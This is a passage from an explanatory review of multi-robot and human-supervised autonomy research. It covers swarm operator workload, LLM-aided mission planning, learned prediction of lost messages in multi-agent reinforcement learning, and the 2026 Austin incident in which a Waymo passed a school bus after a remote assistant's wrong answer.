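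On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles while the visitors watched. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily all at once. One person could clearly direct a swarm of about this size for hours, but needed other people to swap batteries, watch for hazards and walk through the launch area to revive drones that had been knocked out.

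The next day's shift showed that a commander can be busy with hardly any vehicles to direct. The radio network kept failing for the first hour and a half, and every vehicle had to be restarted each time the network was. No vehicles flew early in the shift, yet the commander's average workload was 50.3, almost the same as the 50.5 of the day before and much higher than an estimate based on fan-out would have been.

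### When the swarm changes size

Swarms rarely stay the same size, because robots break down, run out of power or return from repair. In April 2026, Hunt and colleagues published two online studies, with 34 participants in total, of how such changes affect workload. Each participant watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

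In the first study, 16 people watched groups of 4 to 20 drones that stayed the same size or grew or shrank by two drones between clips. People tended to rate their workload higher after the group shrank, and lower after it grew, than when it had been that size all along. Their accuracy hardly changed.

The second study had 18 participants and used groups of 8 to 24 drones, with group size changing by up to 16. The effect on workload ratings was still present when the size changed by four, but faded with larger changes. When the size changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

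Hunt and colleagues conclude that effort lingers after a small decrease and that a large change resets it. A simpler explanation is that people who have just rated a clip 5 tend to rate the next one 5 as well, unless it is obviously different. The studies cannot rule this out because the ratings are their only measure of workload.

Hunt and colleagues advise adding robots gradually and using large changes to clear leftover workload. Adding robots gradually seems sensible, but the accuracy results are evidence against large increases. Spotting a missing dot is also very different from commanding a swarm, where software can report a missing robot by itself. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more of their time giving tasks and handling new problems.

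### From an instruction to a checked plan

Northrop's operator had to turn the commander's plan into commands by hand. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that gives part of that job to a language model. The system is designed for emergencies such as a fire at a chemical plant.

The system first translates the mission's rules into temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and in what order. One rule might require a rescue to follow eventually whenever a robot detects a casualty. Software uses these rules to work out the orders in which tasks can be done. A language model then breaks each task into steps, using a library of earlier plans and what the robots have detected. The operator can correct the result before another program assigns the steps to robots.

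In one simulated gas fire, the preferred plan was to smother the flames with a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes without finding any, so the system switched to a backup plan that used water. The drone found water within 35 seconds, and a ground robot fetched and sprayed it.

In simulations with 40 robots, the system completed 96 per cent of tasks, compared with 76 per cent for the best alternative. In one 11-minute mission, a single operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, although Chen and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as sparse. Many of the inputs were probably quick confirmations, but the operator had little time to think about any of them.

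Eighteen volunteers, three of them experts, then made plans with and without the system. With it, the average plan quality score rose from 7.9 to 9.0, and the non-experts' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48. The abstract also reports a 49 per cent fall in "physiological stress", but the results section gives 49 per cent as the fall in workload on a questionnaire, and the reported fall in stress was 11.2 per cent.

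The logic checks the order of tasks, but a person still has to judge whether the steps make sense. When the researchers removed the human check, the quality score dropped from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. The check added about 13 seconds to each plan, which looks well worth it. Experts made more corrections than non-experts and had better plans. With only three experts, it is hard to say how much the corrections contributed to the better plans, but non-experts could easily come to rely too much on the model and approve whatever it proposes.

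The hardware test was much smaller, with eight robots and three operators in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. The robots finished all their tasks, relying on a motion-capture system to track their positions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own system assumes perfect communication and robots that can carry out every step. At Fort Campbell, communication failures and robots that couldn't complete their steps caused a lot of trouble.

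### Do group commands reduce what a person needs to know?

In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues built an OFFSET interface on which the operator shades areas to search or avoid. Each robot plans its own route so that the swarm spends more time in the areas marked as important. The same drawing works for swarms of different sizes and still applies when robots drop out, so the operator can give the order without knowing how many are left.

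To judge how long a search will take, or whether an area that looks empty really is, an operator needs to know how many robots are still searching and what they can see. In the Raytheon team's swarm, drones with forward-facing cameras read the codes on walls, while those with downward-facing cameras read the codes on roofs. Suppose 20 drones search a block and three fail. If the others can cover for them, the commander only needs to know that 17 of 20 are active. But if those three had the only downward-facing cameras, that count doesn't show that no drone is searching the roofs.

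Group commands therefore make some details unnecessary but hide others that the commander still needs, and a designer has to work out which are which. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, points out that swarm operators see information that has already been filtered, combined and ranked, so design choices affect what they can notice. A good display would leave out the three failed drones when the remaining drones can cover for them, and show the commander the unsearched roofs when the remaining drones cannot.

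## Learned predictions that stand in for lost messages

When a robot at Fort Campbell stopped communicating, the commander could only guess where it had gone. Robots that base their moves on their teammates' positions can have the same problem several times a second. They usually can't stop or ask a person every time a message is lost, so their software estimates what the message would have contained.

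### Extrapolation

The simplest estimate assumes that a silent robot is still moving as it was when it last reported. If it was 10 metres into a tunnel and heading inwards at 1 metre per second, it should be 20 metres in after 10 seconds. Suppose that the last report was accurate to about 2 metres in position and 0.5 metres per second in speed, both as standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in metres after *t* seconds is

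√(2² + (0.5 × *t*)²)

or about 5 metres after 10 seconds and 30 metres after a minute. By then almost all of the uncertainty comes from the speed, so even a perfect starting position would barely reduce it.

The formula also assumes that the robot kept moving in the same direction. If it turned round just after its last report, 10 seconds later it is back at the tunnel entrance, 20 metres from where the software places it, an error nearly four times the calculated uncertainty.

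Some systems update their uncertainty as links fail and recover. In *Distributed State Estimation for Vision-based Cooperative Slung Load Transportation in GPS-denied Environments*, Pence, Fezell and colleagues (2026) simulated four drones carrying a load on cables. Each drone measured the load's position with its own camera and shared the result. The software treated one camera's reading as accurate to about 35 centimetres, and four independent readings together are twice as accurate as one. When the researchers cut the links for 20 seconds, each drone had only its own reading, so its reported uncertainty grew until the links returned, then shrank again. A supervisor who has lost contact with a robot is worse off than these drones, because they could still measure the load's position.

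### How MARO fills a gap

A neural network can learn how teammates usually move, including when they turn. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) describes MARO, a method that uses such a network for teams that train by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that raise a score. Each agent has a policy, a learned rule that turns observations into actions, and in MARO the policy is designed to take the whole team's observations as input.

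The method starts from a matrix of link reliabilities. The entry *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that agent *i* receives agent *j*'s observation at a given step. An invented team of three, with the third robot behind a wall, might have this matrix:

| | From robot 1 | From robot 2 | From robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 receives | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Robot 2 receives | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Robot 3 receives | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

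If every entry is 1, each agent receives every agent's observations. If the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are 0, each agent has only its own observations. The agents are not given the matrix in advance, so they have to work with any level of communication.

Next comes the prediction. Let *o*ₜ stand for everything the team observes at step *t*, and *h*ₜ for the network's memory of earlier steps. The network predicts the change Δₜ, and software adds it to the current observations:

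predicted *o*ₜ₊₁ = *o*ₜ + predicted Δₜ

During training all the messages are available, so the software can compare each prediction with what happened. The network outputs a probability distribution over possible changes, and training minimises

loss = −Σᵢ log *p*(Δₜⁱ | *o*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

For each agent *i*, the penalty is larger when the network assigned a lower probability to the actual change. With simple probabilities, the penalty would be 0.7 for an outcome assigned a probability of 50 per cent and 4.6 for one assigned 1 per cent.

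During operation, each agent runs its own copy of the network. The agent uses a teammate's message if it arrives and the network's prediction if it doesn't. For example, if a teammate last reported its position as 4.0 metres and the network predicts a change of 0.3 metres, the agent acts as if the teammate had reported 4.3. If the next message also fails to arrive, the next prediction starts from 4.3, so an error in the first estimate carries over into the second.

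Santos and colleagues tested MARO on six simulated tasks with four learning algorithms. They picked or adapted tasks in which agents need each other's information, because sharing it made no difference in several standard tasks. The rival methods replaced missing observations with zeros, and one also gave the policy a flag marking each gap. Santos and colleagues count MARO as equal to or better than every rival in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm.

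MARO did badly in a foraging task, scoring 0.35 and 0.44 with two of the algorithms, while replacing lost messages with zeros and a flag scored 0.52 and 0.59. Agents that received no messages scored 0.38 and 0.55, so the predictions seem to have hurt performance. Santos and colleagues list only the result with the second algorithm as a defeat, although their table shows a clear gap for both.

The likely cause is that the policies had trained only on real messages. When the researchers also dropped messages during training and replaced them with predictions, the scores rose to 0.52 and 0.60, level with the best competing methods. A policy can apparently learn how much to rely on unmarked estimates if its training includes them. Nobody tested predictions marked as estimates, so the comparison doesn't show whether marking them would have helped.

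### Learning most from the actions that helped

A new version of MARO from July 2026 changes which examples the predictor learns from. In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) argue that the original predictor wastes effort because it weights every step equally, so it also learns to predict the many random moves agents try in training and the habits they later drop.

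Their version uses the advantage, written *Â*, which the learning algorithm already calculates. It measures how much better things went after an action than a second network, the critic, had predicted. Suppose the critic predicts a total score of −10. The agent acts and scores −1, and the critic now predicts −6 for the remaining steps. The estimated total is now −7, which is 3 higher than before. The advantage adds up these differences over the following steps, giving later ones less weight.

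Each training step then gets a weight of

*w*ₜ = max(0, 1 + *λÂ*ₜ) ÷ the average of this quantity over the batch

and the new loss is the average of *w*ₜ × (−log *p*(Δₜ | *o*ₜ)). The constant *λ* controls how much the advantage matters, and Kafadar and colleagues set it to 1. Before the division, an advantage of +1 gives a weight of 2, an advantage of 0 gives 1, and an advantage of −1 or below gives 0.

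Successful actions get more weight because the policy is changing. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more common, so they will soon appear more often in the predictor's data. Kafadar and colleagues derive the weight by approximating how the prediction loss will change when the policy updates. The multiplier in their derivation varies from step to step, but they replace it with the constant *λ* for simplicity, so the final rule is partly heuristic.

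Because of the zero weight, the predictor learns nothing from the steps that went worst, which may include those where a teammate got stuck. It might therefore show a broken-down robot carrying on as planned. The tests did not include breakdowns, so this is a guess.

### Where the 20 per cent comes from

Kafadar and colleagues compared the two predictors on five of the earlier tasks, with two to four agents each. In HearSee, one agent knows the target's position but not its own, and the other sees both agents but not the target. In two tasks called SpreadXY, each agent sees only one of the two map coordinates. In SpreadBlindfold, agents see only themselves and the targets. In SpeakerListener, a fixed speaker has to tell a moving listener where to go. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

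| Task | No messages: original | No messages: value-aware | 20% arrive: original | 20% arrive: value-aware | All arrive: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −102.6 | −37.5 | −35.9 | −26.3 | −24.4 |
| SpreadXY, 4 agents | −1264.4 | −1133.6 | −981.7 | −937.0 | −834.4 |
| SpreadXY, 2 agents | −213.8 | −188.9 | −171.4 | −163.5 | −153.8 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −422.0 | −424.6 | −421.5 | −423.5 | −423.4 |
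| SpeakerListener | −27.0 | −27.4 | −26.6 | −29.0 | −27.2 |

The headline result is an average gain of more than 20 per cent in mean returns (the team's average total score) under heavy message loss. This matches the average of the six comparisons in the first three rows, which cover the tasks where the original predictor got much worse. Most of that average comes from HearSee, with gains of 63 and 27 per cent, while the other four gains range from 5 to 12 per cent. Across all five tasks, the average gain is about 11 per cent.

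Kafadar and colleagues also report a 64.7 per cent fall in variance, but this figure matches the average fall in standard deviation across the same six comparisons. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and its average fall across those comparisons was about 80 per cent. The new predictor's results were much more consistent on either measure.

On the last two tasks, the original predictor did as well without messages as with them, so there was no lost performance to recover. In SpeakerListener, this may be because the target never moves, so one message is enough. Santos and colleagues always delivered the first message in their tests.

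The new weights may not explain the whole gain, because the two predictors also trained on batches of different sizes, 10 examples and 32. The gaps between messages were short except when no messages arrived at all. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so when 20 per cent of messages arrive at random, an agent receives a message from each teammate about every half second, whereas a robot behind rock can be out of contact for minutes.

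### When the policy cannot tell

In both versions of MARO, the policy receives a filled-in value as if it were real. Kafadar and colleagues write that the agent continues "without explicit awareness of the underlying communication failure". A policy trained on complete information can therefore work unchanged, but it can't act more cautiously when its information is a guess. A robot should leave more room around a teammate it last heard from a minute ago than around one that has just reported, but here the policy can't tell the two apart. The predictor's probability distribution could indicate how uncertain each prediction is, yet the policy gets only a single value.

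Using a prediction in place of a lost message matters most when safety depends on the missing value. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) simulated up to 100 warehouse robots in four groups that sometimes lose contact with each other. A neural network fills in the positions of robots in other groups, and a safety filter checks every planned move. Each robot either moves one grid cell at a time or waits, so the filter marks the five cells that an outside robot could occupy next and keeps its own group's robots out of them.

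Sun and colleagues prove that if the positions are exact, a move that passes this check cannot cause a collision between groups at the next step. They acknowledge that when messages are lost, safety depends on the prediction's accuracy. If a robot is actually one cell to the right of its predicted position, it can move into three cells that the filter treats as free.

No robots collided in the safety tests, which used a message loss rate of 20 per cent. To keep the guarantee without relying on the prediction, the filter could mark every cell that a robot might have reached since its last message arrived. On an open floor that is 13 cells after one missed message and 61 after four, so the other robots would soon have to stop and wait. Using an estimate lets them keep moving, but the guarantee no longer holds.

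### Herald's confidence score

*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) presents Herald, an add-on designed for teams that have already trained with perfect communication. Herald also predicts lost messages, but it gives each prediction a confidence score.

The agents in these teams send each other coded summaries of what they have observed and done. A receiving agent gives each message a relevance score *s* and uses the scores to decide how much weight each message gets. When a message is missing, Herald supplies a prediction with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and adds log *c* to its relevance score. This is the same as multiplying its share by *c*:

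weight of message *j* = *c*ⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) ÷ Σₖ *c*ₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

A message that arrived has *c* = 1. Suppose an agent has three equally relevant messages, one of them a prediction with a confidence of 0.25. Each real message gets 44 per cent of the weight and the prediction gets 11 per cent. The prediction would get a third if it were not marked with a confidence. The agent practically ignores a prediction whose confidence is near zero.

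Herald learns to estimate its confidence from its own prediction errors. The training target is exp(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the prediction loss, so a perfect prediction should score 1 and a prediction with a loss of 0.7 should score about 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the prediction is right half the time. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the estimate is right, and Hu and colleagues don't report testing this. An uncalibrated score may still work well for weighting messages, but a supervisor who saw "50 per cent" on a screen would probably misread it.

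Hu and colleagues tested Herald in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. The network lost 90 per cent of messages, so a typical gap lasted ten steps. Each method played 1,000 games in each of five scenarios, with these win rates in per cent:

| Scenario | Perfect communication | Herald | MARO's predictor | Lost messages left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents | 81.8 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
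| 5 agents of two types | 80.8 | 79.3 | 51.2 | 61.9 |
| 3 agents | 93.0 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| 5 agents against 6 | 39.3 | 30.1 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| 6 agents in a corridor | 57.9 | 52.5 | 41.6 | 13.5 |

On average, Herald kept 92.1 per cent of the win rate that the team had with perfect communication. It kept 98 per cent in two scenarios but only 77 per cent when five agents faced six. It also worked at message-loss rates it had not trained on, and when messages were lost in bursts.

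In two of the five scenarios, MARO's predictor did worse than leaving out the lost messages. Evidently, a bad estimate can be worse than none if the policy treats it as accurate. But the comparison puts MARO at a disadvantage, because Hu and colleagues added its predictor to an already trained team, while its designers train the predictor and the policies together.

The table also does not isolate the confidence score's contribution, because Herald has a different network and training method too. In the corridor scenario, removing the part of training that teaches confidence lowered performance by less than 5 percentage points, while Herald's lead over MARO was 11 points. Better predictions probably account for much of the lead.

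Herald also checks the messages that do arrive, in case an attacker has altered them. If a message looks too unlikely given the team's history and the other messages, Herald discards it and uses a prediction instead. A true report of something unexpected can also look unlikely, so Herald may discard it too. When an attack altered only 10 of a message's 33 fields, the team sometimes won more games without the check, because it could still use the 23 correct fields.

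### Estimating what a person knows

A robot may also have to estimate what its human teammate believes, which people rarely state in messages. If it knew which changes a person had missed, it could report only those. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, tried this in a simulated house where most objects had moved while the owner was out.

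The robot follows the owner and keeps two maps. One records where the robot has seen each object. The other estimates where the owner thinks each object is, and starts with the tidy house the owner remembers. Whenever the robot sees the owner, it uses the position of their hips and shoulders to work out which way they are facing and which objects the owner can see. It then updates the second map with those objects' current positions. If the robot loses sight of the owner, it assumes they took a plausible route to where they next appear and saw whatever was visible along it.

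The second map was off by an average of 36 centimetres per object, but the simulated owner noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs by the same method the robot assumed. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge that real people overlook things in plain sight, and add that nobody has yet collected data on what real people in a home or workplace are aware of. They also ran the software on a real robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

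In another test, a language model picked which of the missed changes to mention before a task such as cooking. With one prompt, 77 per cent of its picks were relevant, but it left out 59 per cent of the relevant objects. With a second prompt, it left out 14 per cent of the relevant objects, but only 56 per cent of its picks were relevant. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first prompt because they expect people would rather have fewer notices than wrong ones. That makes sense for a missing saucepan, but failing to mention a hazard on a factory floor could be far worse than giving a few needless warnings.

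### What a supervisor's screen should show

If the map draws estimated and reported positions alike, a supervisor, like MARO's policy, cannot tell them apart. To judge an estimate, the supervisor needs its age, source and uncertainty. With the numbers from the start of this section, a label might read: "Estimated from last known speed. No report for 40 seconds. Two chances in three of being within 20 metres." The supervisor can then tell that a robot estimated to be 10 metres from a door may be on either side of it.

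Age is the easiest of these to display, as with the fading colours on the Northrop team's map. But age alone is a poor guide, because a five-minute-old position is fine for a parked robot and useless for a moving one. *A Novel Indicator for Quantifying and Minimizing Information Utility Loss* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that multiplies a penalty for delay by a penalty for error, each relative to what the receiving robot's task can tolerate. The receiver cannot know the error in its estimate without the missing message, so it has to estimate the error too. In simulations, using this measure to decide which messages to send first made tasks about 33 per cent more reliable than using age alone.

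Knowing an estimate's source helps the supervisor see what could make it wrong. A learned prediction relies on the robot behaving as robots did in training, so a supervisor who knows that a ramp has flooded has good reason to doubt it. Knowing the source also prevents double counting. In MARO, every agent runs a copy of the same network, so two robots that place a silent third robot in the same tunnel could be making a shared error rather than confirming each other. A shared error is a mistake that two supposed checks make together because they depend on the same data, model or assumption.

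The stated uncertainty is useful only if it is calibrated. Developers can check this by collecting many cases in which the system gave two chances in three and counting how often the robot was within the stated distance, which should be about two-thirds of the time. They should check short and long gaps between messages separately, since good results after one second could hide bad ones after a minute.

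None of the studies of predicted messages tested people. Two other studies from 2026 measured how well people keep track of a robot. *SPIRIT* (2026) asked 15 people whether touch feedback and a mixed-reality display helped them understand a robot's state and uncertainty. Participants rated, for example, whether they felt able to anticipate the robot's actions, but people can feel well informed and still be wrong.

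*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) used a more direct method. As a stand-in for rescue work, participants walked between places found by a robot and solved a word puzzle at each one. The researchers froze the task at intervals and asked participants what they knew about the robot and their surroundings. They compared an augmented-reality display with a mobile screen that carried equivalent information, so the study tested how to present information, not whether to mark estimates.

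Tests may be lacking because of how researchers design interfaces. Tian and colleagues observe that systems for supervising robot fleets typically assume a reliable link, in which case there are no filled-in values to mark. Researchers could test the effect of labelling directly by showing two groups of supervisors the same predictions, labelled for only one group, and counting how often each group acted on the wrong ones.

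## A robotaxi asks a remote assistant: the Austin school bus incident

A machine that lacks a fact can ask a person instead of relying on a prediction, but people make mistakes too. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out.

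The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Just before 8 a.m. on a clear, dry day, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop signs were extended on arms from the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped.

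The Waymo, heading east towards the front of the bus, was the first vehicle to stop. (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) wrongly puts it behind the bus.) Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed on the Waymo's right before the assistant replied. When the Waymo set off, the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

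### What nobody has established

The NTSB has not published what the assistant saw, which could have been live video, a still picture or footage from only some of the car's cameras. The three cars in the lane beside the bus drove between it and the Waymo, and one guess is that they briefly blocked the view. Another is that they made the bus look inactive, since drivers are supposed to stop for an active one.

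The prompt's wording may also have contributed. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the signals were off or that the vehicle was not a school bus. The NTSB does not report whether the assistant could have answered "I can't tell".

It also doesn't give the time between question and answer. A delay of a fraction of a second probably didn't cause the mistake, because the signals were apparently on when the Waymo stopped and the stop arms were still out when it left. Any clear picture taken in between should have shown the bus signaling traffic to stop. A picture frozen from before the signals came on, or a camera angle that hid the lights and arms, could have misled the assistant.

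It is also unclear how confident the car's own software was that the signals were active, and whether the car would have set off without the remote assistant's "No". The order of events suggests the answer mattered, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### The investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, had been investigating how Waymos drive near school buses since 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta incident that prompted the investigation. A Waymo came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus, then drove round the front and down the other side, passing near children getting off.

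Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars that December and explained the fault in a filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. It finished installing a fix on 17 November, about three weeks before it filed the recall.

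The incident on East Oltorf Street happened eight weeks after the fix. Nobody has shown that the old fault caused it, and this time a remote assistant answered the car's question before the car moved.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened another, called a recall query, into whether the fix was adequate. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to the filing as reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

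The fix evidently did not stop cars from passing school buses, but it may have made this less common. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the new query. Without the dates of the incidents and the distance driven, outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell.

Waymo replies that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, somebody has to witness the violation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports totals of 19 violations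 recorded by Austin's school district and six by Atlanta's schools. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing.

Phil Koopman, who has researched self-driving car safety for about 30 years, estimates that Waymo's record around school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, by what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Waymo says its cars had 90 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. Both could be true, because encounters with school buses make up very little of that distance. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. A pause would have kept its cars off the road while school buses were running and preserved any safety benefit for the rest of the day.

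The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA could demand a new or wider recall as a result of its query.

### Advice that the car may reject

Most US self-driving companies limit remote assistants to giving advice. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven self-driving companies to ask how they use such staff. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely, and that a truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

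Waymo described its system in more detail in its letter to Markey. Its assistants do not watch cars continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The request goes to a free assistant with the right training, and an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The software keeps driving in the meantime and resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an answer arrives. If an answer arrives, the software can use or reject it.

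Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo judges them on correctness and speed. An assistant who makes a mistake must be retrained before returning to live work.

The car can reject the assistant's advice, but this protects much better against a dangerous path than against a wrong fact. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's sensors could detect the cyclist whatever the assistant had advised. But the road past a school bus may be clear even when the signals are active, so a check for obstacles will not necessarily stop the car. To reject a wrong "No", the software has to estimate for itself that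 the signals are active and give that estimate more weight than the answer, even though it may have asked because it was unsure.

The same difficulty applies to a promise from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if an assistant's picture was out of date. A car can detect such a conflict only if its own sensors and software have the relevant fact right.

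### Tesla's assistants can drive

Tesla also limits its assistants in most cases to advice and simple commands, such as changing the destination or moving the car a short distance. As a last resort, they can drive the car directly. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when they take over, and its software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla allows this so that an assistant can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

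Waymo has a much narrower tool for a car stuck in a traffic lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road. Specially trained staff in the US can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Delay is more dangerous when the assistant is driving. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so if the video arrives that late, the assistant sees the car more than a metre behind its actual position. A brake command then takes more time to reach the car. Tesla's speed limit keeps these distances short, and its system checks the connection before accepting commands. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported in July that one of Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA had been classified as a remote operator collision. Remote driving therefore adds a risk that advice alone does not, though moving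 a stranded car quickly may prevent other crashes.

### Latency and the Markey report

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026. The report includes the following one-way latencies. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad | – |
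| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office criticises the companies for each setting its own latency limit. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. The companies had argued in their letters that latency matters less for assistance because the car's software does the driving.

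Waymo also argued that physical distance matters less than the route a message takes through the network, since its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies, correctly, that messages to Waymo's overseas centres take two-thirds longer, but the difference is 100 milliseconds. A car at East Oltorf Street's 35 mph limit travels about 1.6 metres in that time, and 78 metres if an assistant takes five seconds to answer. The assistant's time to look and reply therefore matters much more than the extra network delay to the Philippines.

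Cutting that time could make answers worse. In field trials cited by Mutzenich and colleagues, operators needed about 29 seconds to grasp a situation even when the machine identified its problem. A yes-or-no question about a bus is easier, but an assistant who answers within seconds may have little chance to notice that a passing car is hiding the stop arms.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the software resolves most of them itself. Waymo is right about the count. Figures on how often assistants answer wrongly and how often cars act on the wrong answers would be more useful, but the letters don't include those either.

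Markey's office also objects that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold local driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules of the places they serve. This criticism probably has little bearing on the Austin mistake, because the assistant involved was in Michigan. Markey's office does ask, however, whether that person held a US licence.

The report's most relevant criticism is that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo had claimed only that its software can reject advice, not that it always recognises bad advice, but a passenger or a parent at a bus stop could easily take the claim as a stronger promise.

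Markey (2026) then asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, though he accepted that it is "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. Members of both parties have raised concerns about the practice. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, had asked the Transportation Department in February to investigate Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

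### How much should a "No" count?

A car should not always accept an assistant's answer, even when the assistant is very reliable. Suppose the car's software gives a calibrated 90 per cent probability that a bus's signals are active, and the assistant is right 98 per cent of the time, whether the signals are active or not.

In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active 900 times. The assistant wrongly answers "No" in 2 per cent of these cases, or 18 times. In the other 100 stops the signals are off, and the assistant correctly answers "No" 98 times. The car therefore receives "No" 116 times, and the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

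18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16 per cent

The assistant's answer should lower the car's estimate of the chance that the signals are active from 90 per cent to 16 per cent, which is still about one in six. Software that used only the assistant's record would put the chance at 2 per cent, because it would ignore the evidence that made the car stop.

This calculation assumes that the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the car's uncertainty. In practice, glare or a passing van might make a scene hard for both the car and the assistant to interpret. If the assistant is right only 80 per cent of the time in such scenes, 1,000 stops produce 180 wrong "No" answers and 80 correct ones. The probability that the signals are active after a "No" is then 69 per cent. A company therefore needs to know how accurate its assistants are on the questions that cars send, which are likely to be harder than average.

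### When to hold the stop or ask again

Whether 16 per cent is low enough to go depends on the costs of being wrong. Suppose that passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly for an inactive one. If *p* is the probability that the signals are active, going has an expected cost of 100*p* and waiting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The car should go only if

100*p* < 1 − *p*

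which means that *p* must be below about 1 per cent. At 16 per cent, the car should hold its stop.

With these numbers, asking only once is pointless, because the car should wait whether the assistant answers "Yes" or "No". A single "No" would be enough for the car to proceed only if the software had started with a probability below about 33 per cent.

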